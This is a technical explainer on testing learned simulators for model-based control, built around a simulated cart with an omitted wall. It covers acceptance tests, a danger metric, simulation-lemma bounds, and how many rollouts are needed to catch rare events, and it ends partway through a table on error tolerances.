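# Validating learned simulators for rare but critical transitions in model-based control

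## Learned simulators and how they are tested

A learned simulator, also called a learned dynamics model or world model, predicts a system's next state from its current state and an action. Engineers fit these simulators to recorded data, or have a language model write them as code, when nobody has a complete set of equations for the system or when the equations run too slowly. Robots, vehicles and game-playing programs use them to try out actions before taking any, so a controller can act on a wrong prediction. Testing the simulator beforehand is meant to catch such errors.

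This section's vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn to act from rewards. A state is the set of numbers that describes a system at one moment, such as the position and velocity of a cart on a straight track. An action is whatever the controller can set at that moment, such as the push from the cart's motor. A transition is one step of the system, consisting of a state, an action and the state that follows. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Running a policy from a starting state produces a sequence of transitions called a rollout. Each step has a reward, a number that encodes the task, and the return is the total reward over the rollout.

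### A cart and a wall

In *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, a single-author preprint from August 2026, Aguilar Martín studied learned simulators on a simulated cart of this kind, with a wall in its way. The paper's systems are small, move without randomness, and were built to make one kind of failure visible, so its results can show that the failure happens and how it works, but not how common it is in real machines.

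The cart has position x and velocity v. The action a runs from −1 (full push left) to 1 (full push right). Each step lasts 0.1 seconds and follows two equations:

v′ = v + 0.1 × (3a − 0.3v)

x′ = x + 0.1 × v′

The 3 is the gain, which sets how hard the motor pushes. The 0.3 is the drag, which would limit the cart to a top speed of 10 under a constant full push. Aguilar Martín varied the wall's position between 2 and 10. Whenever the equations put x′ at or beyond the wall, the cart's next position is set instead to the wall's position and its next velocity to zero, so it stops without bouncing.

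Suppose the wall is at position 8 and the cart is at 7.9, moving right at speed 2 with the motor at full push. The equations give a new velocity of 2.24 and a new position of 8.124. That position is past the wall, so the true next state is position 8 and velocity 0. Contact with the wall is a mode, meaning a region of states and actions with its own rule of motion.

Reward depends only on position:

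r(x) = 0.3 / (1 + e^((x + 6)/0.5)) + 1 / (1 + e^((12 − x)/0.5))

The formula gives a reward of about 0.3 per step well to the left of −6, about 1.0 well to the right of 12, and almost zero in between, with smooth transitions. Every rollout lasts 80 steps and starts with the cart at rest between −0.5 and 0.5. From 0, a full push left brings the cart to −6 in 22 steps. A full push right would bring it to 12 in 33 steps on a clear track, but every wall position in the study blocks the way to the larger reward. The sensible strategy is therefore to go left and stay there, and a constant push left gives an average return of about 17.7.

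### How a simulator is learned

An engineer who did not know the cart's equations would record some rollouts, often under random actions, and split them into transitions. Each transition pairs a position, velocity and action with the next position and velocity. The simulator has to predict the next position and velocity from the other three values, and the engineer hopes it will also predict well for combinations that are not in the recordings.

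Neural networks are the most familiar choice. Training adjusts the network's weights until its predictions are close to the recorded next states. In a common design, used in *Warm Starting Neural Dynamics Models From Few Jacobian Samples* (2026), the network predicts only the change from one step to the next, which is then added to the current state. If the system reports camera images, the network can first compress each image into a short list of numbers and make its predictions in that form. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), points out that an auditor cannot easily see what physical information survives the compression.

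Video world models predict the images themselves, frame by frame, in response to actions. Genie, one of the better-known examples, learned controllable environments from unlabelled video. The output of these models is easy to view, but Wang and colleagues warn that convincing images can still show incorrect physics.

The third kind is a program that a language model writes from a description of the system, usually with some sample transitions. The program then computes the next state without the language model. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), another survey, identifies this separation as the main advantage, since the code gives the same answer every time and people can read, replay and check it. Some methods search over many drafts. GIF-MCTS, which *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes, has a language model edit the program repeatedly and keeps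 the versions that best fit the recorded transitions.

These programs can be very good. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, an earlier companion paper on board and card games, Aguilar Martín (2026) had a language model write the rules of Connect Four as a Python module. A standard search algorithm using that module beat the same language model choosing its moves directly by 29 games to 1. Some systems now combine different kinds of simulator. In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent keeps track of a scene in persistent code while a learned video model draws it.

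### Planning by random shooting

A simulator only makes predictions, and something else has to turn them into actions. The planner behind most of the cart results is model-predictive control by random shooting, which *Neural Network Dynamics for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning* (2017) combined with a neural-network simulator. It works like this:

1. Measure the current state of the real system.
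2. Generate many candidate action sequences at random, all of the same length. That length is the planning horizon, H.
3. Run every candidate through the simulator from the current state, feeding each predicted state back in to get the next one.
4. Add up the predicted rewards along each candidate.
5. Carry out the first action of the best candidate and throw the rest away.
6. Return to step 1.

Written as a formula, the planner looks for the actions a₀, …, a_(H−1) that maximise

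R(ŝ₀, a₀) + γR(ŝ₁, a₁) + … + γ^(H−1) R(ŝ_(H−1), a_(H−1))

where R is the reward, ŝ₀ is the measured state, every later ŝ is a prediction, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can give later rewards less weight. Random sampling solves this only approximately. Researchers still use it because the simulator is its only learned part, which is the reason that *Warm Starting Neural Dynamics Models From Few Jacobian Samples* gives for the choice: if one simulator leads to better control than another, there is no second learned component to confuse the comparison.

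The controller executes only the first action of each plan, then replans. *Deep Online Learning via Meta-Learning* (2018) explains that each new plan starts from a fresh measurement, so small prediction errors do not accumulate from one decision to the next. They still accumulate within a single plan. Replanning offers much less protection against an error that the simulator repeats every time the planner uses it.

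The cross-entropy method instead samples in several rounds, and after each round it shifts its sampling towards the sequences that scored best.

For the cart, Aguilar Martín used a horizon of 40 steps (four seconds) and 200 candidate action sequences per decision, which comes to 8,000 predictions for each action and about 640,000 over an 80-step rollout. If every step of a candidate gets its own independent random action, pushes left and right mostly cancel, and the simulated cart hardly leaves the starting area. No candidate then reaches either reward, and the planner never queries the simulator near the wall, so it behaves the same whether or not the simulator includes the wall. The candidates therefore hold each action for a block of steps, and the planner also tries three constant sequences: full left, no push and full right. With these changes, the search can reach both plateaus.

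### The acceptance test

Before a controller plans with a learned simulator, the simulator normally has to pass an acceptance test. The engineer holds out some recorded transitions from training. The simulator predicts the next state from each recorded state and action, and a prediction counts as correct if it falls within a chosen tolerance of the recorded next state. The simulator passes if the share of correct predictions reaches a set threshold.

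Aguilar Martín's standard test for the cart draws 40 rollouts under uniformly random actions, which gives 3,200 transitions. To pass, a simulator must predict every transition to within 0.01 in both coordinates. The number of rollouts comes from the companion paper, and the tolerance is a representative value, about 0.06% of the distance between the two reward plateaus. Neither is based on an engineering requirement.

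The pass mark deserves as much attention as the tolerance, because two reasonable-sounding tests can give opposite results for the same model. In one comparison, a small neural network trained on cart rollouts that never touched the wall had an average error of 0.0035 away from the wall and a largest error of 0.05. It would pass a test that limits average error to 0.01, but it failed the test on every transition. The network had only eight hidden units, so this result is little evidence about modern neural simulators.

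When a language model writes the simulator, the same data is often used both to revise the program and to test it. In the companion paper, the language model receives the transitions that its program got wrong and rewrites the code, for up to five rounds. The program passes once it reproduces the whole sample, which is the same sample that guided the rewriting. *Mind-Studio* (2026), a system for partially observable games, replays a validation set after each draft, returns up to 20 mismatches and asks for a local patch, at most three times. This validation set also guides the patches, so it is no longer an independent check on them.

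Aguilar Martín rescored 650 programs on fresh rollouts from the cart and two other simulated systems. All of them had scored perfectly on their own samples, but 40 (6%) failed on the fresh rollouts, which is a good reason to hold data out. Many of the programs came from overlapping sets of rollouts, so the 6% describes this collection and is not an estimate for language models in general.

### The mode-blind simulator

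Testing on held-out data does not help if that data has the same gap as the training data. Aguilar Martín wrote a simulator by hand that uses the cart's two equations but leaves out the wall rule. This simulator is mode-blind, meaning that it omits one mode but is correct everywhere else. It stands in for the program that a language model might produce from a description that doesn't mention the wall.

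In the earlier example, where the cart is at 7.9 and moving right at speed 2, the mode-blind simulator predicts position 8.124 and velocity 2.24. The true velocity is zero, so the error is more than two hundred times the tolerance. Away from the wall the simulator has no error, because both versions run the same arithmetic. The neural network above instead makes small errors in many places.

The mode-blind simulator therefore passes the acceptance test with a perfect score if none of the 40 random rollouts touches the wall, and almost certainly fails otherwise. The chance that no rollout touches the wall depends on how rarely random actions carry the cart that far. A stricter tolerance makes no difference, because there are no small errors to detect.

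### Prediction, control and safety

Passing the test shows only that the simulator predicts well on the transitions in the sample. It does not show whether a controller that plans with the simulator will perform well on the real system or, separately, whether that controller will be safe.

A simulator that predicts accurately can still lead to poor control. Aguilar Martín's companion paper gives an example from a small board game with a tie-break rule that decides only 2.5% of games under random play but about half of the games between competent players. A simulator that omitted the rule passed its acceptance test with a perfect score and was right about at least 98% of the states that came up in the planner's search. Over 4,800 games against an opponent that planned with the true rules, the planner using this simulator scored 40.4%, compared with 49.5% in an even match. The few states the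 simulator got wrong were the ones that decided games. The problem is starker with the cart, where a random-shooting planner using the mode-blind simulator heads right, toward a reward it can never reach.

A simulator that predicts poorly can still support good control. Aguilar Martín also built a cart simulator with the drag doubled, which failed the acceptance test every time because every rollout exposed the error. Yet over 20 test episodes, the planner earned exactly the same return with this simulator as with the true equations, because going left is the right plan at either drag. An acceptance test can therefore reject a usable simulator as well as accept one that badly harms control, which is why Aguilar Martín defines danger by the return lost through using a released simulator and not by its prediction error.

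Safety should be measured separately from return, which may leave out harms that people care about. Wang and colleagues define a safety cost separate from the reward, and they note that a simulator can keep all the information needed to predict reward but lose information needed to tell safe actions from unsafe ones. The cart's reward, for example, contains no penalty for a collision. A controller that hit the wall at full speed, reversed and then drove to the left plateau would lose some return for the extra time but none for the impact, even if the cart carried a passenger.

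Calling the controller safe requires specifying what must not happen, for example that the cart must never touch the wall at a speed above 1, and then checking the controller against that requirement. Every plan will pass a collision check run inside the mode-blind simulator, even a full push to the right, because that simulator contains no wall.

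## Danger as an expected cost

A measure of danger has to combine the loss a simulator causes in use with the chance that it gets used at all. A mode-blind simulator does no harm if the acceptance test rejects it, or if its errors never change what the controller does. Aguilar Martín first assigns a cost to a single simulator, then averages that cost over every simulator a procedure might release.

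### Play cost

Play cost compares three returns on the real system:

play cost = (J_truth − J_model) / (J_truth − J_rand)

J_truth is the planner's average return when it plans with the true dynamics. J_model is the same planner's average return when it plans with the learned simulator, and J_rand is the average return of uniformly random actions. The simulator stays fixed throughout. The episodes in each average differ in the cart's starting position and in the random numbers the planner or random policy draws. Aguilar Martín used the same episode seeds for all three averages so that an easy starting position could not favour one of them.

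A play cost of 0 means the planner lost nothing by using the simulator. At 1, it lost its whole advantage over random actions, and above 1, it did worse than random actions on average. The play cost is negative when the planner happens to do better with the wrong simulator than with the true dynamics.

With the wall at position 8, the planner's average return was 17.77 with the true equations and 0.02 with the mode-blind simulator. Random actions averaged 0.53. The play cost is therefore

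(17.77 − 0.02) / (17.77 − 0.53) = 17.75 / 17.24 ≈ 1.03

These averages came from 20 episodes. A rerun with 100 gave 1.014, with a 95% interval from 1.001 to 1.033.

### From play cost to danger

The same procedure can produce a good simulator from one set of recordings and a bad one from another. Aguilar Martín defines the danger of the procedure as

D_N = E[play cost × 1{accepted}]

where N is the number of rollouts in the acceptance test and 1{accepted} equals 1 if the simulator passes and 0 if it fails. This expectation runs over the training rollouts, the acceptance rollouts and any randomness in how the procedure builds the simulator, such as a network's starting weights or a language model's sampling. The variation between episodes is already inside the play cost.

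Write X for the play cost and G for acceptance. Rejected simulators contribute zero, so only the accepted ones count:

D_N = E[X × 1{G}] = E[X | G] × P(G)

When the probability of acceptance is above zero, danger equals that probability multiplied by the average play cost of the accepted simulators.

It is tempting to use a simpler product, E[X] × P(G), in which the first factor is the average cost of every simulator the procedure builds, accepted or not. Aguilar Martín's earlier paper on games wrote danger as a plain product of this kind, with one play cost for the omitted rule. The definition of covariance shows when that is safe:

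Cov(X, 1{G}) = E[X × 1{G}] − E[X] × P(G)

The first term on the right is the danger and the second is the simpler product. They are equal exactly when the covariance of cost and acceptance is zero. This happens, for example, when the procedure always produces the same simulator or when the test result is independent of the cost.

Aguilar Martín gives a counterexample in which every accepted simulator has a cost of 1 and every rejected one would have had a cost of 0. If half of them pass, the danger is 1/2, but multiplying the acceptance probability by the mean cost over all simulators gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. For a general acceptance probability p, the gap is p(1 − p). The product can therefore differ from the danger even when all accepted simulators have the same cost.

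Multiplying the programs' average cost by the test's acceptance rate overstates the danger when the test tends to reject harmful programs. Suppose a language model writes the cart simulator from 40 training rollouts and includes the wall only if at least one of them touches it. The programs that Aguilar Martín collected for the cart came close to this pattern. Each set of 40 rollouts misses the wall with probability of about 0.63, so about 63% of the programs are mode-blind and cost 1.03, while the rest cost nothing. If each program is then tested on 40 fresh rollouts, all the correct programs pass, as do 63% of the mode-blind ones, for an overall acceptance rate of about 0.77. The average cost before testing is 0.65, so the product is 0.65 × 0.77 ≈ 0.50. The actual danger is 1.03 × 0.63 × 0.63 ≈ 0.41, which makes the product too high by about a fifth.

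Sometimes an engineer knows the acceptance probability but only a range for the costs. If every accepted simulator costs between c₋ and c₊, then

c₋ × P(G) ≤ D_N ≤ c₊ × P(G)

No tighter bounds are possible from this information, because a procedure attains one of the bounds if the simulators it accepts all have cost c₋ or all have cost c₊.

### The danger of the cart simulator

The hand-written mode-blind simulator is the easy case, because it is the same program every time and its play cost is a constant. Only the test's verdict varies. About 1.14% of random rollouts touch a wall at position 8, so the chance that 40 independent rollouts all miss it, and the simulator passes, is about 0.63. The danger is

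D_40 ≈ 1.03 × 0.63 ≈ 0.65

A separate estimate of how often random rollouts touch the wall gave an acceptance probability of 0.66 and a danger of 0.68. When Aguilar Martín ran the whole test 300 times, the simulator passed 66.7% of the time, so the second decimal place in these estimates means little.

With the wall at position 4, the play cost is still 1.03, but the danger is only 0.003 because random rollouts touch the wall far more often. The simulator would do just as much harm if it were used, but it almost never is.

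When language models wrote the programs from a description that omitted the wall, the accepted programs had an average play cost of 0.508 (interval 0.34 to 0.67). This is about half the mode-blind simulator's cost of 1.03, because roughly half the samples contained a wall contact from which the model could learn the rule. Many of the accepted programs were correct, so multiplying 1.03 by the acceptance rate would have been wrong for this procedure.

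Danger does not penalize rejection, so a procedure that rejects every simulator has zero danger but is useless. The same problem arises for classifiers that can decline to answer. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the error rate among accepted predictions from the joint probability that a prediction is both wrong and accepted. It uses the joint probability to judge a whole system and the error rate among accepted predictions to inform a patient whose prediction the system has already accepted. Its metric, which is based on the joint probability, substantially changed the ranking of methods on five of six datasets.

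The same division works for simulators. Suppose a procedure accepts one simulator in a hundred, and every accepted one has a play cost of 1. The procedure's danger is 0.01, which helps an engineer choose between procedures as long as the acceptance rate is reported with it. For someone who has received an accepted simulator, the relevant figure is its play cost of 1.

### Prediction error and failure rates

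Average prediction error can be tiny even when danger is large. In one 40-rollout sample that included the wall, Aguilar Martín found 4 contacts among 3,200 transitions. The mode-blind simulator predicts the other 3,196 exactly. Even if its error on each of the four contacts were 4.2, the value measured in the paper's probe of the wall region, its average error over the sample would be about 0.005, half the tolerance of 0.01. The simulator would therefore pass a test on average error even with the wall in the data.

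*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos et al., 2020) found that a model's one-step prediction score did not always correlate with how well a controller performed with it. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert et al., 2023) surveyed the many attempts to train models for control rather than prediction accuracy. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky et al., 2021) gives the explanation closest to the cart example, which is that a controller may seek out the small fraction of states where an accurate model is wrong, or act in ways that never expose the errors of an inaccurate one.

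Worst-case error, the largest error at any state and action, at least reflects the missing wall, but it also reflects errors that don't affect the planner's performance. In another experiment, Aguilar Martín replaced the wall with a smooth patch of extra drag around position 4 and left the patch out of the simulator. Random rollouts exposed this error slightly more often than they exposed a missing wall at the same place (18% against 14%), yet at the milder of two settings it did not harm the planner's performance. Worst-case error also doesn't depend on the acceptance test. Doubling the cart's test to 80 rollouts reduces the danger from 0.65 to 0.41 but doesn't change the simulator's largest error.

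Danger also differs from the failure probability of a fixed controller, which is the chance that one particular controller does something bad in an episode, such as driving the cart into the wall. The planner with the mode-blind simulator did this in all 20 episodes, so its estimated failure probability is 1. The danger is lower, at 0.65, because the procedure releases that simulator only about 63% of the time.

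The difference matters when someone runs the procedure once and installs the result on a thousand carts. With probability 0.63, all thousand drive to the wall and stay there; otherwise, the simulator is never deployed. A danger of 0.65 therefore does not mean that about 650 carts will fail.

### The simulation lemma

Prediction error does limit the loss of return under a certain condition. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved this for a learning algorithm that models the states it has visited often. They needed to know how accurate the model had to be before the algorithm could rely on it.

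Kearns and Singh call a model of a Markov decision process with n states an α-approximation if its rewards and transition probabilities are all within α of the true values. Let T be a number of steps large enough that later, discounted rewards hardly matter, and let G be the largest possible return over T steps. Their simulation lemma guarantees that if α is of the order of (ε / (nTG))², every policy's return in the model is within ε of its real return.

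The proof separates paths that include a transition whose true probability is below a small threshold β from all other paths. The paths with such a transition have a total probability of at most βnT, so they can contribute little to the return. On the other paths, an error of α in a transition probability is a relative error of at most α/β, so over T steps a path's probability changes by a factor between (1 − α/β)^T and (1 + α/β)^T. Setting β to the square root of α keeps both the contribution of the first group and the error on the second small.

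Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the form that is now standard. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and γ discounts later rewards. At every state, the model's reward is within ε_R of the truth, and the absolute differences between its next-state probabilities and the true ones add up to at most ε_T. If V is a policy's expected discounted return in the real system and V̂ its return in the model, then

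|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

At each step, the simulator can add an error of up to ε_R through the reward. It can also assign up to ε_T/2 of the probability to the wrong states, and no state is worth more than 1/(1 − γ), the return from receiving the maximum reward at every step. The error from one step is therefore at most ε_R + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)). The same error may recur at every later step, so the total discounted error is at most this amount divided by 1 − γ.

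The bound is demanding. With γ = 0.99, perfect rewards and ε_T = 0.02, the model misplaces at most 1% of the probability per step, but the bound allows an error of 99 when the largest possible return is 100. Lobel and Parr showed that part of this is overcounting, because probability that has already gone to the wrong states cannot go wrong a second time. Their corrected bound is

|V − V̂| ≤ 1 / (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

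which gives about 50 in the same example. They also constructed a two-state system that reaches the bound exactly, so no better analysis can lower it without further assumptions.

All this concerns one policy run in two systems. A planner chooses its policy by using the model, which adds a step. Let π be the best policy for the real system and π̂ the best policy for the model. The loss from using π̂ splits into three parts:

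V(π) − V(π̂) = [V(π) − V̂(π)] + [V̂(π) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The middle part cannot be positive, since π̂ is the best policy in the model. The lemma bounds each of the other two parts, so Lobel and Parr conclude that planning in the model loses at most twice the lemma's bound. The problem on the cart is the last part, the gap between the return the simulator predicts for the chosen plan and the return the plan actually earns.

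The lemma gives no false assurance about the cart, because the mode-blind simulator does not meet the lemma's premise. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) states a version for episodes of fixed length, in which the two distributions of final states differ by at most min{1, Hε}. Here H is the number of steps and ε bounds the one-step error in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The cart moves without randomness, so even a slightly wrong prediction has an error of 1. The bound is then also 1, which any two distributions satisfy.

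*On Training in Imagination* (2026) avoids that difficulty for deterministic systems by measuring the distance between states. Its method requires the distance between two next states to be at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the state-action pairs that led to them. The wall violates this requirement because a cart that just reaches it stops, while one that falls slightly short keeps its speed.

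### Why an average cannot replace the uniform bound

Nobody can check every state and action of a real machine, so engineers usually have an average error over recorded transitions. This average can't replace the uniform bound in the lemma, because the argument applies the bound at whatever state the policy reaches next, while the average describes only the recorded states, weighted by how often each appears.

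Suppose a model is wrong only on transitions that make up a fraction p of the data. Its average error shrinks to zero as p does, but the resulting loss in control performance need not shrink, because a planner that steers toward those transitions encounters them in every episode, however rare they were in the data.

On the cart, the mode-blind simulator's error rate depends on the policy that chooses the actions. In the sample with four wall contacts, the simulator is wrong on 0.1% of transitions. Under a constant full push right from position 0, the same simulator is wrong on 55 of 80 steps, or 69%. The cart reaches the wall on step 26 and the motor keeps pressing it there through step 80, so each of those steps is a contact in which the simulator wrongly predicts that the cart will move through the wall.

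Average model error can support a bound if something else limits how far the policy departs from the data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second simulation lemma of this kind, with one term for average model error and another for the difference between the evaluated policy and the policy that collected the data. The second term is large when the data are collected randomly and the planner pushes steadily right, and collecting more random rollouts does not reduce it. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that, because the original lemma is tight, improvement has to come from changing what the model learns to predict accurately.

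### Objections to the definition

The reference planner in the play cost formula is not optimal and can choose badly even with the true equations. With a stronger patch of extra drag on the track, the planner whose model included the patch often took the smaller reward on the left, while the planner whose model omitted it pushed through and reached the larger one, giving a play cost of −0.745. Negative values like this can cancel real losses in the expectation, making a procedure that is sometimes very harmful appear safe.

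An optimal reference would remove the negative values, but it would also attribute the planner's own weaknesses to the simulator. Using the same planner on both sides isolates the simulator's effect, which the acceptance test is meant to assess. A simpler way to prevent the cancellation is to count negative play costs as zero. The factorisation still applies because it holds for any cost.

Danger still depends on both the simulator and the planner. When Aguilar Martín replaced random shooting with one configuration of the cross-entropy method, the play cost of the mode-blind simulator was statistically indistinguishable from zero, because the plans sampled in that search seldom went past the wall. An engineer who changes the planner therefore has to measure danger again.

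Dividing by J_truth − J_rand is also a problem when the planner barely beats random actions even with the true dynamics, because the denominator is then close to zero and small differences in return produce enormous play costs. Random returns can also be erratic. In the 100-episode rerun on the cart, random actions had a median return below 0.001 but a maximum of 10.58, because a few rollouts wandered to the left plateau. The planner with the mode-blind simulator beat random actions in 86 of the 100 episodes, although its average return was lower, so a play cost above 1 is a poor guide to a typical episode.

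Replacing the random average of 0.53 with zero hardly affects the conclusion for the cart, since the play cost changes from 1.03 to 1.00 and the danger from 0.65 to 0.63. On tasks where the ratio's denominator is small, the raw loss is the better figure, and publishing it alongside the ratio takes no extra work. The raw loss on the cart was 17.72 units of return per episode in the rerun.

A more serious gap is that the cart's return does not account for impacts. Under a constant full push from position 0, the cart hits the wall at a speed of about 5.5, but the play cost would be the same if it hit the wall slowly.

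The definition can cover such harms because X need not be a loss of return. Let X be 1 if the released controller ever breaks the earlier safety requirement by hitting the wall at a speed above 1, and 0 otherwise. The expectation is then the probability of releasing a controller that does so, and it factorises as before. A small chance of disaster can still be hard to detect in an average over mostly harmless outcomes, which is why tail measures such as conditional value at risk are used.

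Finally, danger depends on where and how people use the controller. Each J averages over starting positions between −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose the carts instead start at rest at −10. A 40-step plan can move them at most about 7.2, which is short of the wall, so the planner never queries the simulator where it is wrong. The carts stay on the left plateau and the play cost is zero. If the acceptance test still starts near 0, the simulator passes as often as before, but the danger falls from 0.65 to zero.

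The reverse mismatch is worse. If the test rollouts start at −10, they almost never reach the wall, and the simulator nearly always passes. If the carts then start at 0 in actual use, the danger is close to 1.03. The same simulator can have almost any danger from zero to the planner's whole advantage, depending on where the test rollouts and the working carts start. This is a reason to report both starting positions with the danger, since a measure that ignored them would give the same figure for harmless and ruinous uses. When nobody knows where the carts will start, an engineer can calculate the danger for several plausible starting ranges and plan around the highest value.

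## How sampled tests miss rare events

The danger formula uses the probability that the acceptance test passes a bad simulator. For a mode-blind simulator, that probability depends almost entirely on the rarity r, the probability that one test rollout contains the critical event. For the cart, the critical event is touching the wall.

### The miss probability

One rollout misses the event with probability 1 − r. If the rollouts are independent and all use the same random policy and the same range of starting positions, two of them both miss it with probability (1 − r) × (1 − r), and N of them all miss it with probability

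P(miss) = (1 − r)^N

The cart's physics, the number of state variables and the method of building the simulator affect the chance of missing the event only through r. When r is small, this chance is close to e^(−Nr), where Nr is the expected number of test rollouts that contain the event. The chance that every rollout misses the event is about 0.7% when Nr is 5, 37% when Nr is 1 and 90% when Nr is 0.1.

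Aguilar Martín estimated r for each wall position from 30,000 random rollouts:

| Wall position | r | Chance that 40 rollouts all miss | Danger, N = 20 | Danger, N = 40 | Danger, N = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1352 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.003 | 0.00001 |
| 8 | 0.0114 | 0.63 | 0.818 | 0.650 | 0.410 |
| 10 | 0.0024 | 0.91 | 0.930 | 0.886 | 0.804 |

The play cost hardly changes across the wall positions in the table (1.03 at the first two, 0.98 at the last), so nearly all of the difference in danger comes from the miss probability. Doubling the test to 80 rollouts removes over a third of the danger with the wall at 8 but less than a tenth with the wall at 10.

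The danger grows as the event gets rarer in the test rollouts, because the planner with the mode-blind simulator drove into the wall in every episode, wherever Aguilar Martín put it. In most testing, a rare fault does little harm because it is also rare in use. If the cart in use touched the wall only as often as the test rollouts do, and each episode with a contact counted as a loss of 1, the expected loss would be r(1 − r)^N, which is never more than about 0.009 for N = 40. With the wall at 10, the danger is almost a hundred times that.

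To have a probability of at least 1 − δ of seeing the event once, an engineer needs

N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − r)

For a 95% chance, δ is 0.05. The cart then needs 21 rollouts with the wall at 4, about 262 with the wall at 8 and about 1,247 with the wall at 10. These numbers are close to 3/r, because ln 20 is almost exactly 3. A test of 40 rollouts is too small for this system. Each rollout lasts eight seconds, so the longest test would take less than three hours on a real cart.

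*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to test-drive the car for at least 100 million miles to be reasonably confident that it is worth deploying, and for about 300 million miles to be 95% confident, by the 3/r rule. In the paper's experiments, a simulated humanoid was trained for 300,000 episodes to stand, and then fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A 95% chance of seeing one fall would take about 330,000 random test episodes, more than were used in training.

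### What a clean test rules out

All these sample sizes require a value for r, and an engineer who has never heard of the wall cannot supply one. What the engineer does have, after a clean test, is N rollouts without the event. The miss formula then gives an upper confidence bound, the value of r at which a clean test would have had only a 5% chance:

r_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≤ ln(20)/N ≈ 3/N

For 40 rollouts, the 95% upper bound on r is 7.2%. The value of r for the wall at 4 is above this bound, but the values for the walls at 8 and 10 are far below it, so a clean test of the standard size is weak evidence against a wall at either position. The 95% means that if r is above the bound, fewer than 5% of tests come out clean. It is not the probability that r is below the bound given a clean test, which also depends on how likely a wall was before the test.

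The bound is useful partly because nobody has to name the event. Let r be the probability that a random rollout exposes any error larger than the tolerance. A test that finds no such errors limits r, their combined rate, including errors the engineer never thought of. The test is an independent check only if the simulator is final before the engineer draws the test rollouts.

A learned simulator can have a low error rate under random actions and still be useless for planning. In the companion paper on games, Aguilar Martín proved the ln(1/δ)/N bound for programs that infer a game's hidden state from a player's observations, then built a small game called Beacon to show the bound's limits. A faulty program for Beacon produced no mismatches in 8,156 checks across 2,000 random play-throughs. By the bound, with 95% confidence, at most 0.15% of random play-throughs would expose an error. The planner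 using that program lost every game, though it would have been expected to win half in a fair match. The bound was correct for random play, but competent players reach the faulty part of the game every time.

Statistical model checking is the established field for tests of this sort. Its methods run simulations and use a statistical test to decide whether a property holds with the required probability, instead of exhaustively searching the system's behaviour. Aguilar Martín describes the cart's acceptance test as a statistical model-checking procedure without the error bounds. To add these bounds, the engineer chooses in advance an error rate that the test should catch and how often the test may miss it.

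By the sample-size formula, a test needs 299 rollouts to have a 95% chance of rejecting any simulator that is wrong on at least 1% of rollouts. The engineer should also check how often the test would reject a simulator that is good enough. For example, a simulator with the cart's drag set 3% too high has an error above 0.01 on only about one rollout in 10,000, and does not harm the planner. It would pass the 299-rollout test about 97% of the time.

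Estimating an error rate takes more data than checking that it is below a limit. The Chernoff–Hoeffding bound requires ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) rollouts to estimate a probability to within ε with confidence 1 − δ. For half a percentage point at 95% confidence, that is about 74,000 rollouts. The bound covers every possible rate, so it requires more rollouts than necessary when the rate is known to be small.

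These calculations would improve most acceptance tests, which often have no stated reason for their size, but the engineer must still choose which error rate to design for. With the wall at 10, an error on 0.24% of random rollouts removes nearly all of the planner's advantage. Moving the wall a little further away would lower that rate without making the simulator much safer.

### Averages hide large errors

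The test described so far rejects a simulator for a single bad transition. Many tests instead use a summary of the errors, and in some summaries the simulator's error on a rare event doesn't show up even when the event is in the sample.

In the earlier sample of 3,200 transitions with four wall contacts, the mode-blind simulator's mean error stays under a limit of 0.01 even with an error of 4.2 at each contact. The simulator is also right on 99.875% of transitions, so it passes any test that requires 99% accuracy. Its root-mean-square error is 0.15, fifteen times the limit, because squaring the errors before averaging gives large errors more weight.

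In general, an error of size e on a fraction p of transitions adds pe to the mean and e√p to the root mean square. The root mean square is more sensitive to rare errors, but a test that limits it to 0.01 would still miss an error of 4.2 that affected fewer than about six transitions in a million. More data does not help a test on the mean, because if contacts keep making up the same share of transitions, the mean converges to pe and the test only becomes more certain to accept. The strict test improves with every rollout, because each one is another chance to see the event.

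High accuracy scores are misleading for the same reason. Aguilar Martín's second test system is a pendulum that swings against a hard stop. Two programs that the language model Qwen wrote for it got the crucial rule, how the pendulum behaves at the stop, wrong but still scored 0.9997, which is one bad transition in 3,200. The strict test rejected both, but someone who saw only the scores could easily have concluded that the programs were nearly finished.

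### Why a tighter tolerance does not help

When a test passes bad simulators, a natural response is to lower its tolerance. To measure the effect of doing so, Aguilar Martín took several faulty cart simulators and estimated from 20,000 random rollouts how often a rollout exposes an error above 0.01. Aguilar Martín then used the miss formula to predict a pass rate from each estimate, and measured the actual rate with 300 independent tests of 40 rollouts each.

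The simulator that omitted the wall at 8 had a predicted pass rate of 66.2% and a measured rate of 66.7%, as given earlier. (The estimate of r in this run was 0.0103, which agrees with the 0.0114 in the table above within sampling error.) With the wall at 4, both rates were 0.3%. The simulator with 3% too much drag had a predicted rate of 99.4% and a measured rate of 99.7%. The simulator with doubled drag never passed.

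The paper then varied the tolerance, using 2,000 rollouts for each fault. The table gives the share of rollouts that exposed an error:

| Tolerance | Wall at 8 omitted | Drag 3% too high | Drag doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1.25% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 1.25% | none seen | 100% |
| 0.1 | 1.25% | none seen | 0.4% |
| 0.3 | 1.25% | none seen | 0.4% |
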